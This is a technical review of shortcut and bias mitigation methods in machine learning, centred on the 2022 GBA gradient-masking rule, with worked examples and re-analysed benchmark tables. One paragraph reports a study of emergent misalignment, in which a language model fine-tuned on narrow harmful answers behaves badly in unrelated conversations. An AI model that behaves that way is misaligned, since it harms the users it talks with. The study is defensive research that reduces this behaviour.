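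The full method had little effect on ordinary accuracy, which fell by 1.3 points on natural language inference and 0.8 on paraphrases and rose by 1.3 on fact checking. Its score on PAWS was still poor at 46.5%, which is worse than random guessing because the task has only two possible answers. An earlier method in the same comparison reached 57.4% on PAWS but lost nearly six points on ordinary paraphrases.

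These scores are probably somewhat optimistic. Ghaddar and colleagues chose the layer and both thresholds using the out-of-distribution test sets on which they report results, which they acknowledge is not ideal. To limit the effect, they used the same settings for all three tasks, and they found that nearby settings worked about equally well. Someone with only skewed data couldn't tune the method this way.

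### Masking words instead of features

Later work on text often went back to changing the words instead of the features. One advantage is that a person can read a masked sentence and see what is missing.

Seeberger, Freisinger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing to Unseen Disaster Events*, trained a classifier to sort social media posts from floods, wildfires or bombings into categories such as infrastructure damage or missing people. A classifier trained on past disasters may learn cues such as the hashtag #JakartaFlood, which are useless in the next one. They used simple rules and a tool that finds names to list the tokens likely to be such cues, including named people and places, hashtags and numbers. During training, they replaced each listed token with a blank half of the time. They also trained a biased classifier on only the listed tokens, mixed its prediction into the main model's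 with a weight of 0.1, and dropped it at test time. A third component gave each type of disaster its own attention weights.

They measured performance by F1, a score that combines precision and recall, averaged over the categories:

| Version | HumAID | CrisisLex | TREC-IS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 68.6 | 51.8 | 50.4 |
| An existing masking method | 69.1 | 54.4 | 52.7 |
| Full method | 70.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |
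| Full method without masking | 70.3 | 55.5 | 53.9 |

Masking adds at most 0.8 points to the other two components, yet a masking method on its own gains more than two points on two of the three datasets. The biased classifier and the separate attention weights therefore seem to provide most of what masking could add. Training the biased classifier separately, as an older method does, reduced F1 to between 20 and 26. Seeberger and colleagues suspect that this classifier had learned more than the bias and so kept the main model from learning essential features.

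A fixed list works when people know what kinds of words to distrust. *DBR* (2025) instead finds shortcut tokens with integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one and picks up reliance that a single gradient can miss. It masks the highest-scoring tokens and compares the model's predictions for the original and masked text. It then penalizes differences between the two predictions, using a penalty based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

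*DBR* estimates how much of a shortcut each training example contains, and uses that estimate as the probability of masking the example's top tokens. It doesn't mask them in every sentence because some may be genuine evidence, and removing them changes the meaning. An example with no apparent shortcut usually stays whole. This *mask condition* is simple, but it depends on an estimate for the whole example and doesn't check whether any particular token is a shortcut.

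*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests for reliance more directly. The word "never" often appears in contradictions, but a given model may not rely on it. *UNMASK* uses a language model to rewrite examples so that the suspect cue disappears and the correct answer stays the same, then checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. Of ten suspect patterns in natural language inference, BERT relied on nine and a related model, RoBERTa, on six. Debiasing with the confirmed patterns raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.6 points. In sentiment classification, the test found no reliance on shortcuts, and debiasing against the suspect patterns brought no improvement.

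*Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026) also returns to the idea of penalising reliance. It flags suspicious words and adds the average of their squared attribution scores to the loss, much as Ross and colleagues did with pixels. The words stay in the text, despite the method's name. The paper tries a second penalty, which pulls the model's features for the original text and an altered version closer together, but the attribution penalty worked best alone on the hardest changes of domain.

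*TAME* (2026) includes the kind of control that the noise experiments lacked. The paper is about emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on a narrow set of harmful answers starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. After ordinary training, a Llama model behaved this way in 8.6% of responses. Removing 40% of the training signal at random reduced the rate to 8.0%, while removing the 40% with the highest attribution scores reduced it to 0.4%. In a Qwen model, the rate rose from 4.5% to 6.4% with random removal and fell to 0.1% with targeted removal. Both methods discarded the same amount, so the benefit must have come from which tokens were removed.

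## The 2022 mask rule that asks whether the bias predictor is right

Filter-drop and the attention modules that followed it suppress whatever helps to predict the attribute, which on skewed data includes features of the animal, such as antlers. Kurmi and colleagues faced the same problem in adversarial training, where the bias predictor often infers colour from the animal. They reasoned that the predictor's mistakes should show when this happens. Their method, Gradient Based Activations (GBA), appeared at the AAAI conference in 2022. It computes a new mask for every training image, and the mask depends on whether the bias predictor predicted that image's attribute correctly.

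### The rule line by line

GBA keeps the feature extractor F, the classifier C, the bias predictor D and the reversed gradient of adversarial training, and adds a mask between F and C. For a training image with features f₁, f₂ and so on, it works as follows:

1. D computes a raw score, or logit, for each value of the attribute, here "grey" and "coloured". GBA takes the largest logit, s, which belongs to the value that D predicts.
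2. A backward pass gives the gradient gₖ = ∂s/∂fₖ for each feature.
3. An indicator q is +1 if D's prediction matches the image's attribute label and −1 if it doesn't.
4. The mask is mₖ = 0 if q · gₖ > 0, and mₖ = 1 if q · gₖ ≤ 0.
5. C receives mₖfₖ in place of fₖ.

The rule deletes the features that raise the bias predictor's winning logit when the predictor is right, and those that lower it when the predictor is wrong. It keeps all other features, including any with a gradient of exactly zero.

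In the second case, the formula only removes the competing features. On a poster, Kurmi and colleagues use the word "emphasize" for what this does to the features used by the predictor, but the formula doesn't amplify anything, since no weight is larger than 1.

GBA takes the gradient of the top score, an idea from Grad-CAM, but uses only its sign, while Grad-CAM treats its size as the feature's importance. Two earlier methods also used the size. In *Attending to Discriminative Certainty for Domain Adaptation*, Kurmi, Kumar and Namboodiri (2019) used a network that predicts which source an image came from. They estimated how uncertain the network was because of noise in the image, and calculated the gradient of this uncertainty for each feature. They then reversed the gradient's sign, multiplied it by the feature's value and kept only the positive products, so a strong feature with a steep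 gradient counted for more than a faint one. *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization* (2020) uses no bias model. During training it mutes the features with the highest gradients, so that the network has to predict the class from its other features.

Multiplying by the feature's value also avoids a small problem with signs. In a linear predictor, a feature with a value of −3 and a gradient of 1 lowers the logit by 3, yet GBA would count it as evidence for the prediction. The problem doesn't arise where features cannot be negative, which is normally true just before the last layer of ResNet-18, the image network Kurmi and colleagues used for photographs.

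### What the rule assumes

The rule rests on two assumptions:

- If the predictor is right, it is using bias features, so the classifier should do without them.
- If the predictor is wrong, it is using class features, so the classifier should have them.

Kurmi and colleagues illustrate the second assumption with a predictor that outputs "greyscale" just because the image shows a deer. The features behind that prediction contain no information about colour, so they should be safe to use.

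The second assumption is more plausible than the first, because a trained predictor that gets something as obvious as greyness wrong probably based its prediction on the animal. The assumption is less reliable early in training, when the predictor's errors are mostly random.

The first assumption is much weaker. On skewed data, a predictor that uses only the class is right almost as often as one that uses colour perfectly, so a single correct prediction is almost no evidence of which kind made it. A mistake is strong evidence, because a predictor that uses colour perfectly never makes one.

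### Three variants and a coloured deer

Kurmi and colleagues compared the full rule with two simpler versions. GBA-n (*naive masking*) sets q to +1 for every image, so it always deletes the features that support the prediction. GBA-c masks only when the predictor is correct, and otherwise passes all features to the classifier unchanged.

A small invented example shows how they differ. Suppose that the network has four features, "deer", "horse", "grey" and "coloured", each 1 if the property is present and 0 if it is absent. Real features are rarely this tidy. The bias predictor computes

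grey logit = 2 deer − 2 horse + 1 grey − 1 coloured

and the coloured logit is the same number with the opposite sign. This predictor gives some weight to colour, but twice as much to the animal.

A coloured deer has "deer" = 1 and "coloured" = 1. Its grey logit is 2 − 1 = 1 and its coloured logit is −1, so the predictor wrongly outputs "grey". The gradients of the grey logit are 2 for "deer", −2 for "horse", 1 for "grey" and −1 for "coloured".

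- GBA-n deletes the features with positive gradients, "deer" and "grey". Since "horse" is 0 anyway, the classifier receives only "coloured".
- GBA-c does nothing, because the prediction is wrong. The classifier receives "deer" and "coloured".
- The full rule multiplies the gradients by −1, which makes those of "horse" and "coloured" positive, and deletes these two. The classifier receives only "deer".

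The full rule does exactly what a debiasing method should do here, and naive masking does the opposite. The same calculation for all four groups gives:

| Image | Prediction | GBA-n passes | GBA-c passes | Full rule passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured deer | grey (wrong) | coloured | deer, coloured | deer |
| Grey horse | coloured (wrong) | grey | horse, grey | horse |
| Grey deer | grey (right) | nothing | nothing | nothing |
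| Coloured horse | coloured (right) | nothing | nothing | nothing |

### How naive masking entrenches the bias

With naive masking, neither "deer" nor "horse" reaches the classifier on any image in the table. This is because the predictor outputs "grey" for every deer and "coloured" for every horse, so the evidence for its prediction always includes the animal, and naive masking deletes that evidence.

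This matters most for the bias-conflicting images, which are the only ones that can teach the classifier to trust the animal over the colour. Take a classifier with one weight wₖ from each feature to the class "deer". If p is the probability that it gives to "deer", and y is 1 for a deer and 0 for a horse, the gradient of its loss is

∂L_c/∂wₖ = (p − y) · mₖfₖ

Where the mask is zero, the gradient is zero too, so the weight doesn't change. Training on an image of a coloured deer can then correct the weight of "coloured" but not the weight of "deer", so the classifier learns nothing about antlers from that image, however badly it does on it.

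What the classifier learns about colour depends on how much colour information the mask misses. In the table, aligned images reach the classifier empty, so it can learn only that coloured animals are deer and grey animals are horses. This reverses the original shortcut, but the classifier is still biased.

In a real network, many features carry colour, and the mask is unlikely to catch them all. Suppose there is a second grey feature, also 1 for every grey image, to which the predictor gives a weight of −0.1 in the grey logit. Redundant features can easily end up with odd weights like this. The predictions stay the same. For a grey deer, the second grey feature has a negative gradient, so naive masking lets it through. For a grey horse, the predictor outputs "coloured", the gradient changes sign, and naive masking deletes the feature. The classifier therefore sees the feature 950 times with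 the label "deer" and never with the label "horse". The first grey feature gets through only for the 50 grey horses, so it pushes the classifier towards "horse" much more weakly. The classifier ends up with the original shortcut and hasn't learned any animal features that could correct it.

The full rule also lets the second grey feature through for grey deer. But it also lets that feature through for grey horses, together with "horse", so the classifier receives examples in which the animal and the colour do not match.

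The example is more extreme than the experiments. On CIFAR-10S, naive masking left only a small gap, though still in the original direction. The evidence a real predictor uses varies from image to image, and class information is spread over many features, some of which the mask will miss.

### Deleting the deer when the predictor is right

The last two rows of the table show the full rule's weakness. For a grey deer, the grey logit is 2 + 1 = 3, and the predictor is right. All three variants delete both "deer" and "grey", although two thirds of the score came from "deer". Aligned images make up 95% of the training set, and in this example the classifier learns only how common each class is from them.

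Now give the animal no weight at all:

grey logit = 1 grey − 1 coloured

This predictor is right on all four kinds of image. The gradients for "deer" and "horse" are zero, so the mask keeps both features and removes only the colour. The classifier receives "deer" for a grey deer and "horse" for a coloured horse. All three variants give the same result because they differ only when the predictor is wrong. With an ideal predictor, the mask condition is unnecessary and GBA works perfectly.

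A small change in the weights can undo that success. If the weight of "deer" is 0.01 instead of 0 and the weight of "horse" is −0.01, the predictor still relies almost entirely on colour and is still always right. But the gradient of "deer" is now positive for a grey deer, so every variant deletes that feature, just as it would if the weight were 2. Training rarely produces weights of exactly zero, so even a very good predictor will have a positive gradient for many class features.

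Considering the size of the gradient would solve this problem, because the predictor here relies mainly on colour. A rule that deleted only features with gradients above 0.5 would remove "grey" and keep "deer". But considering size can do harm when the predictor relies mainly on the class. With the earlier predictor, "deer" has the larger gradient, so a rule that deleted only the feature with the largest gradient would remove "deer" from a grey deer and leave "grey", which is worse than deleting both.

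The full rule still lets some class information through. In the first example, the classifier gets information about "deer" from the coloured deer and about "horse" from the grey horses. This resembles an extreme form of the reweighting that Ghaddar and colleagues used for text, with aligned images given no weight and conflicting images given full weight. If that is how GBA works in practice, it depends heavily on having enough conflicting images. The running example has 100, and CIFAR-10S has 2,500.

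### What the correctness check contributes

For an attribute with two values, the full rule deletes every feature that pushes the predictor towards the *true* attribute, whether or not the predictor is right. In the example, the two logits are opposites, so their gradients are too. If the predictor is right, the gradient in step 2 is that of the true attribute's logit, and q leaves it unchanged. If the predictor is wrong, the gradient is that of the other logit, and multiplying it by −1 gives the gradient of the true attribute's logit.

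Naive masking deletes every feature that pushes the bias predictor towards the *predicted* attribute. The 2022 rule differs only in selecting the gradient with the true label, which it brings in by checking whether the prediction is correct. In a real network the two logits are not exact opposites, but training pushes them in opposite directions, so this description should be roughly right.

The rule is blunt. With a fixed linear predictor, every grey image gets the same mask and every coloured image gets the opposite mask. The rule removes any feature with a nonzero weight, however small, for one colour and keeps it for the other.

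The shortcut no longer works when the bias attribute has more than two values. Suppose that in Colored MNIST most sevens are blue, and the predictor outputs "blue" for a red seven because of its shape. The full rule deletes features that lower the logit for blue, so it removes the red features only if the predictor has learned to lower that logit in response to red. If red has no effect on the logit, the gradient for the red features is zero and the rule keeps them. Using the logit for red, the true colour, would target these features more directly.

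Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Model Debiasing via Gradient-based Explanation on Representation*, developed a close relative of GBA that keeps the size of the gradient but has no correctness check. They first train an encoder that compresses each input into a short list of numbers, z. One network, d, then predicts the sensitive attribute from z, and another, g, learns the main task from an altered version:

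z′ = z + clip(η₁∇d − η₂∇g)

Here ∇d and ∇g are the gradients of the two networks with respect to z, η₁ and η₂ set the strength of each term, and "clip" limits every change to a small range. Zhang and colleagues say the first term moves z in a direction that makes the attribute harder to predict, and the second in a direction that improves the main task. They alter the numbers in z instead of deleting them because each one may mix sensitive and useful information.

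The method uses the attribute that d predicts, so it doesn't need the true one at this stage. For the coloured deer, which the predictor misclassifies as grey, the first term would lower "deer" by twice as much as it raised "coloured". This is a milder form of naive masking, although the second term may undo some of the damage. But with a weight of 0.01, "deer" would hardly change, so the method avoids GBA's problem with nearly perfect predictors.

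Zhang and colleagues consider it an advantage that d picks up every clue to the attribute, including proxies such as hair length and beards when the attribute is gender. But in skewed data the class is itself a proxy, so antlers indicate "grey" just as a beard indicates "male". Nothing in the gradient of d separates class features, which should be kept, from the proxies that should be removed.

### What the mask does to the feature extractor

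The mask affects the feature extractor as well as the classifier. Kurmi and colleagues expect it to keep the adversarial loss from degrading class features on aligned images. This is hard to reconcile with their first assumption, because if a correct predictor used only bias features, the features it relied on would need no protection.

Whether the protection works depends on which features the adversarial loss uses. In the earlier example of a weight θ that sharpens the response to antlers, the classifier contributed −0.4 to the bracket in the update and the reversed gradient 0.6, which left 0.2 and slowly weakened the response. Suppose that θ affects only the antler feature, and that GBA masks this feature. Two outcomes are possible:

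- If both losses use the masked features, neither gradient reaches θ. The bracket is 0, and the antler feature is safe.
- If only the classifier receives masked features, its gradient disappears but the reversed one remains. The bracket is 0.6, and the network loses the feature three times as fast as before.

The paper has evidence for both outcomes. It defines the bias predictor's input as the unmasked features and calls the masked ones the effective features for the classifier. But it also describes the masked features as the ones used in adversarial training, which fits the first outcome. The predictor also stayed accurate on aligned images, which supports the first outcome because a predictor that uses the class can stay accurate there only if the class features survive.

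If the first outcome is right, the mask may help for a different reason than the assumptions suggest. On aligned images, it would mainly protect class features from gradient reversal, and removing bias features would matter less.

### When the attribute label is missing

Step 3 requires the true attribute of each image. Training data for GBA includes it, but a photograph submitted to the finished classifier usually comes without it. Kurmi and colleagues describe masking only as part of training and give no separate procedure for testing. Their poster presents masking as a way to do "unbiased training", their project page shows it under the heading "Training Method", and the introduction to their code doesn't mention testing.

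The most likely procedure is to drop the mask after training and give the classifier all the features, which requires neither the attribute label nor the bias predictor. In the four-feature example, this works well with the full rule. The classifier has learned the right weights for "deer" and "horse" from the conflicting images, and it has never received the colour features. If its weights started at zero, those for colour are still zero, and it classifies all four groups correctly. GBA-c does less well because the classifier has always received "deer" together with "coloured" and "horse" together with "grey". It gives both features in each pair equal weight, so on a grey deer they cancel out.

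Dropping the mask creates a mismatch because the classifier trained on images with many of their features set to zero and now receives all of them. Dropout, a common technique that zeroes random features during training, corrects for this by rescaling the features, but GBA's equations include no such step.

Applying the full rule at test time would require the attribute label. Every test image in a benchmark has one, but using it would make the results hard to interpret. The mask depends on the true attribute, so the classifier could use the pattern of zeros to distinguish grey images from coloured ones.

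A third option, naive masking, is to assume that the predictor is always right, which needs no label. This would fail on conflicting images, which matter most. After GBA training, the predictor's accuracy on these images was close to zero, so the assumption would be false for almost all of them, and the mask would delete the class features that the predictor had relied on.

Related methods leave the features alone at test time. Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that they don't alter z once training is over, because the model has already learned to pay less attention to sensitive information. A later method from Kurmi's group is equally clear. Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, deal with several bias attributes at once, such as lipstick and heavy makeup in a classifier that predicts gender. They train a separate encoder to capture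 each attribute and add the encoders' outputs to the main network's features, so that the classifier first learns with the biases in plain view. They then remove these additions and fine-tune the main network with the penalty

λ Σⱼ (∇L_c · lⱼ)²

where ∇L_c is the gradient of the class loss with respect to the main features, and lⱼ is the part of encoder j's output that is perpendicular to those features. The penalty is large when a small step along a bias direction would change the class loss a lot. Because of the square, the size of the gradient matters and its sign doesn't, the reverse of GBA. Dwivedi and colleagues need attribute labels only for training, and the finished classifier uses the main network's features without a mask or any extra modules.

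## What the mask rule achieved on benchmarks

Naive masking did far less damage on real photographs than in the four-feature example. Kurmi and colleagues compared their three masks on CIFAR-10S using a ResNet-18 network, and even the naive mask gave higher mean accuracy than plain or adversarial training.

### How much the correctness check adds

The mean below is the average of aligned and conflicting accuracy, and the gap is in percentage points:

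| Training | Aligned | Conflicting | Mean | Bias gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 94.75% | 82.30% | 88.43% | 12.45 |
| Adversarial, no mask | 86.98% | 86.61% | 86.80% | 0.37 |
| Naive mask (GBA-n) | 92.05% | 90.60% | 91.32% | 1.45 |
| Mask only when the predictor is right (GBA-c) | 90.69% | 90.06% | 90.37% | 0.63 |
| Full rule (GBA) | 92.05% | 91.95% | 92.00% | 0.10 |

Kurmi and colleagues write that the naive mask shows a "highly biased trend", which is a strong description of a 1.45-point gap when plain training leaves a gap of 12.45 points. They were describing accuracy curves over the course of training, so the gap may have been wider earlier. They also report that bias and accuracy improve systematically as they add the parts of the rule. The gap shrinks at each step, but accuracy drops by almost a point from the naive mask to the correct-only mask before rising again.

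A narrower claim holds up better. Naive masking leaves a larger gap than adversarial training with no mask at all, 1.45 points against 0.37, so on bias alone the careless mask was a step backwards. Even this is a little uncertain, because the adversarial figure has a spread of 0.80 points. The figures for the two simpler masks have no error bars, and they come from one dataset. The full rule's gap has a spread of 0.31 points in the main results, so the difference between 0.63 and 0.10 could easily be chance. (The main results also give the full rule's aligned and conflicting accuracies the other way round, which at this size makes no difference.)

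The full rule gains 5.2 points of accuracy over adversarial training, and the naive mask alone gains 4.5. The three masks differ only when the bias predictor is wrong, which with the full rule happens mostly on conflicting images, so the large gain they share probably comes from aligned images. This fits the idea that the mask mainly protects class features from the reversed gradient.

The improvement could also come from zeroing features in general, since zeroing random features during training, as dropout does, often improves accuracy by itself. The ablation does not include a random mask of the same size, or a version that keeps the mask but leaves out gradient reversal.

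Kurmi and colleagues ran a significance test on CIFAR-10S that ranks the methods repeatedly and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than a critical amount, here 1.048. The standard formula gives that value for three methods ranked ten times, and the ten rankings could come from ten training runs or from the dataset's ten classes. Kurmi and colleagues conclude that the full rule differs significantly from plain and adversarial training, but they draw no such conclusion about the two simpler masks.

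### A simpler method that does as well

The main comparison covers CIFAR-10S and CIFAR-I, the variant in which ImageNet photographs replace the grey images:

| Method | CIFAR-10S mean | CIFAR-10S gap | CIFAR-I mean | CIFAR-I gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 88.43 ± 0.20 | 12.45 ± 0.40 | 78.67 ± 0.27 | 18.55 ± 0.55 |
| Learning from Failure | 79.49 ± 1.24 | 21.69 ± 2.48 | 71.93 ± 0.47 | 30.14 ± 0.95 |
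| Domain Independent | 92.12 ± 0.15 | 0.52 ± 0.29 | 83.26 ± 0.01 | 10.25 ± 0.20 |
| Adversarial | 86.80 ± 0.40 | 0.37 ± 0.80 | 80.63 ± 0.35 | 9.78 ± 0.71 |
| Adversarial with GBA | 92.00 ± 0.15 | 0.10 ± 0.31 | 84.41 ± 0.14 | 9.35 ± 0.29 |

On CIFAR-10S, GBA does not have the highest accuracy. Domain Independent training does, by 0.12 points, which is within the spread. Wang and colleagues introduced this method together with the dataset. It gives the network two output layers on top of shared features, one for grey images and one for coloured images, and each training image updates only the layer for its own colour. For a test image, it adds the two layers' scores for each class and picks the class with the highest total:

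prediction = the class y with the largest Σ_d s(y, d, x)

where s(y, d, x) is the score that the layer for colour d gives to class y on image x.

In the running example, the grey layer trains mostly on deer and leans towards "deer", while the coloured layer leans towards "horse". Adding their scores roughly cancels these biases. When Wang and colleagues used only the layer for the test image's own colour, accuracy was 88.9%, barely above plain training. With the summed scores, it was 92.0%. Like GBA, the method needs a colour label for every training image. It does not use GBA's bias predictor, reversed gradient or mask, and these components give GBA no measurable advantage over it on this benchmark.

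GBA has the highest average accuracy on CIFAR-I, but its lead is smaller than the table shows. It scores 88.81% on aligned images and 79.46% on conflicting ones, which average 84.14%, so the printed 84.41% probably has two digits transposed. With the corrected average, GBA leads Domain Independent training by 0.9 points. The mask raises accuracy by 3.5 points over adversarial training but hardly changes the gap between aligned and conflicting images, and every method leaves at least nine points of bias.

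### Ten colours instead of two

On Colored MNIST, Kurmi and colleagues used a small network with three hidden layers and reported only overall accuracy on a test set where colour and digit are unlinked:

| Method | 95% skew | 98% skew |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial with GBA | 87.92% | 79.11% |
| Learning from Failure | 85.39% | 80.48% |
| Group DRO | 84.50% | 76.30% |
| REPAIR | 82.51% | 72.86% |
| Adversarial | 80.35% | 64.83% |
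| Filter-drop | 78.44% | 62.31% |
| Plain | 77.63% | 62.29% |
| Domain Independent | 65.82% | 45.39% |

REPAIR resamples the training data to weaken the link between class and bias attribute. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, concentrates training on whichever combination of class and attribute currently has the highest loss.

The mask adds 7.6 points to adversarial training at 95% skew and 14.3 at 98%, its largest gain on any benchmark. Filter-drop, which removes features useful for predicting the attribute, gains less than a point over plain training at 95% and nothing at 98%. This would be expected if it drops the features that identify the digit along with the colour.

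Domain Independent training fails here, probably because it now needs ten output layers, one per colour, and each gets few examples of most digits. Each digit has about 6,000 training images, and at 95% skew about 300 of them are spread over nine unusual colours. The layer for blue, for example, trains on about 5,700 images of one digit and only about 33 of each of the others.

At 98% skew, Learning from Failure moves ahead of GBA, 80.48% to 79.11%, but the difference is smaller than GBA's spread of 1.6 points. The drop from 95% to 98% skew is more informative, with GBA losing 8.8 points and Learning from Failure 4.9. If GBA gets most of its class information from conflicting images, its score should fall more as they become scarce. Kurmi and colleagues stopped at 98%, so their results don't show whether the decline continues. Nam and colleagues had tested Learning from Failure at 99% and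 99.5%, where it scored 74.0% and 63.4%.

The table reuses earlier results for plain training, REPAIR, Group DRO and Learning from Failure. These figures, including the spreads, match Nam and colleagues' table to the last digit. Kurmi and colleagues took their dataset from the same paper, so the comparison is reasonable, but small differences between the implementations could account for a point or two of any difference in scores.

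### Hair colour and heavy makeup

Kurmi and colleagues ran both CelebA tasks, with gender as the bias attribute. The accuracies are percentages:

| Method | Hair: aligned | Hair: conflicting | Hair: mean | Makeup: aligned | Makeup: conflicting | Makeup: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90.58 | 57.35 ± 0.21 | 73.97 ± 0.20 | 92.44 | 31.46 ± 2.45 | 61.95 ± 1.28 |
| Learning from Failure | 88.85 | 80.24 ± 2.16 | 84.55 ± 1.25 | 83.85 | 45.54 ± 4.28 | 64.69 ± 2.29 |
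| Domain Independent | 90.97 | 79.25 ± 3.33 | 85.11 ± 2.67 | 79.88 | 43.24 ± 4.33 | 61.56 ± 2.31 |
| Group DRO | 89.68 | 81.41 ± 1.47 | 85.55 ± 0.88 | 79.28 | 46.24 ± 3.61 | 62.76 ± 2.22 |
| Adversarial | 93.40 | 62.75 ± 3.47 | 78.08 ± 1.79 | 92.07 | 33.79 ± 3.81 | 62.93 ± 2.38 |
| Adversarial with GBA | 90.67 | 83.28 ± 1.83 | 86.98 ± 1.04 | 81.49 | 49.79 ± 3.15 | 65.64 ± 1.55 |

GBA's best result on real data is in hair colour classification. Compared with plain training, it raises accuracy on bias-conflicting examples by 26 points and leaves accuracy on bias-aligned examples unchanged, so the gap between the two falls from 33.2 to 7.4 points. The paper lists almost the same gap, 7.44 points, for Domain Independent training, but that method's two accuracies differ by 11.7 points, so GBA's lead on this measure is larger than the paper reports.

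GBA's result on heavy makeup is much less impressive. Its accuracy on conflicting images is 49.79%, which is no better than chance because the task has two possible answers. The gap between aligned and conflicting accuracy falls from 61.0 to 31.7 points, but 11 points of that reduction come from lower accuracy on aligned images. GBA still has the highest mean in the table, though it leads Learning from Failure by only one point and both figures vary by more than that.

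Nam and colleagues' own runs on heavy makeup gave slightly better results for GBA's rivals. Learning from Failure had a mean of 66.20% and Group DRO had an accuracy of 50.24% on conflicting images, either of which would have beaten GBA. For hair colour, their Group DRO reached 83.40% on conflicting images, level with GBA, but its mean was 1.6 points lower.

### What the comparison with Learning from Failure hides

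Kurmi and colleagues report that GBA is on average 5% more accurate than the second-best method, Learning from Failure. That average is correct, but most of the lead comes from the two CIFAR datasets. GBA leads by about 12 points on each of them, and Learning from Failure does worse there than plain training. Across the two CelebA tasks and the two versions of Colored MNIST, GBA's average lead is 1.1 points.

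Learning from Failure assumes that images that conflict with the bias are hard to classify. On CIFAR-10S, a plain network already classifies 82% of them correctly, so difficulty is probably a poor way to identify them there. Outperforming Learning from Failure on such datasets therefore shows little about how well the mask works.

The two methods also solve different problems, since GBA trains with attribute labels and Learning from Failure does not. The labels should give GBA a clear advantage, so a near tie at 98% skew is a fairly good result for Learning from Failure. Domain Independent training, Group DRO and REPAIR are fairer comparisons because they all use attribute labels. GBA matches the best of those three on CIFAR-10S and beats the best of them on each of the other benchmarks by 1 to 3.5 points.

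### Extrapolating gradients instead of masking features

By 2025 there were stronger results on Colored MNIST from a method that masks nothing. Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler presented GERNE at the ICCV conference that year, in *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025). (They use the abbreviation GBA too, but for group-balanced accuracy, the average over all combinations of class and attribute.)

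At each training step GERNE draws two batches of images. One has the same skew as the training data, and the other is less skewed. If a share α of a class has a given attribute value, and the attribute has A possible values, then the share in the second batch is

α + c(1/A − α)

where c is a setting between 0 and 1. Among deer, α is 0.95 for grey and A is 2, so with c = 0.5 the second batch is 72.5% grey. GERNE computes the loss on each batch, L_b for the skewed one and L_lb for the other, and trains on

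L_lb + β(L_lb − L_b)

The difference between the two gradients approximates the direction in which the network changes when skew decreases, and β sets how much further to move in that direction. In expectation, this is the same as training on a batch in which the share of grey deer is α + c(β + 1)(1/A − α). That share is 50% when β = 1 and 27.5% when β = 2, so at β = 2 the rare coloured deer outweigh the grey ones. When β is above about 3.2, the share would be negative and training tends to diverge.

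With c = 1 and β = 0, GERNE reduces to plain resampling, which shows the network every combination of class and attribute equally often. Asaad and colleagues report this as a separate row, and it turns out to be the most interesting one. The table also gives each method's gain over plain training in the same paper:

| Method and where the figure comes from | 95% skew | Gain | 98% skew | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
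| GBA (Kurmi and colleagues) | 87.92% | 10.3 | 79.11% | 16.8 |
| Resampling (Asaad and colleagues) | 91.98% | 9.8 | 88.15% | 22.3 |
| GERNE (Asaad and colleagues) | 92.16% | 10.0 | 88.30% | 22.4 |
| GERNE without attribute labels in training (Asaad and colleagues) | 90.98% | 8.8 | 87.41% | 21.6 |
| Learning from Failure (Kurmi and colleagues) | 85.39% | 7.8 | 80.48% | 18.2 |
| Learning from Failure (Asaad and colleagues) | 84.79% | 2.6 | 71.03% | 5.2 |

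GBA and GERNE improve on plain training by about the same amount at 95% skew, but GERNE improves on it by much more at 98%. GERNE's raw scores are 4 points higher than GBA's at 95% and 9 points higher at 98%, but the two papers did not run quite the same test. Plain training scores 82.17% in one paper and 77.63% in the other at 95% skew, and the scores for Learning from Failure differ by more than nine points at 98%.

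Resampling comes within 0.2 points of GERNE at both levels. Anyone with the attribute labels that GBA requires could resample instead, without training a bias predictor or interpreting gradients. Resampling is less effective on CIFAR-10S, where Wang and colleagues found that showing rare combinations more often raised accuracy only from 88.5% to 89.1%. Without random crops and flips to vary the repeated images, accuracy fell to 79.2%. GBA's 92.0% is clearly better, but its standing on this dataset is based on the 2022 figures because neither GERNE nor the other recent comparisons below include CIFAR-10S.

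### Why most recent figures don't line up

Asaad and colleagues report worst-group accuracy on CelebA hair colour, but Kurmi and colleagues don't. GBA's worst-group accuracy was at most 83.3%, its accuracy on conflicting images, because that figure is an average over groups. GERNE reached 92.0% with attribute labels for the training and validation data, 86.3% with labels for validation only, and 74.2% with none. These figures can't be compared with GBA's because GERNE used a larger network, ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet. Asaad and colleagues also say they chose settings in the fully labelled case by worst-group accuracy on the *test* set, which would make the 92.0% somewhat optimistic.

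*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) corrects a trained network without attribute labels or retraining, and raises its worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 43.4% to 53.8%. The same paper lists a much higher accuracy, 88.9%, for Group DRO, which uses attribute labels for both training and validation.

Results can also look further apart than they are because papers average accuracy differently. *BiasEdit* (2026) uses an image-editing model to add conflicting examples to the training data. It reports 94.35% on Colored MNIST at 95% skew, an average that gives aligned and conflicting images equal weight. In the test set behind GBA's figures, colour is random, so only about one image in ten has its digit's usual colour. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) still builds its test set of coloured digits that way. Reweighting *BiasEdit*'s results to match that mix lowers its score to about 92.2%, close to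 GERNE's. Its plain network drops from 88.1% to 79.1%, close to the 77.6% in Kurmi and colleagues' table, so the choice of average accounts for most of the gap between the two plain networks.

The choice of when to stop training matters even more. *BiasEdit* compares two ways of selecting the final version of a network: by accuracy on validation images with the same skew as the training set, or by accuracy on the conflicting test images. On Colored MNIST at 99% skew, selecting by test accuracy instead of validation accuracy raises Learning from Failure's accuracy on conflicting images from 50.4% to 71.0% and lowers its accuracy on aligned images from 94.7% to 82.3%. Earlier papers often selected by test accuracy, which nobody could do in practice. Kurmi and colleagues don't describe how they selected theirs.

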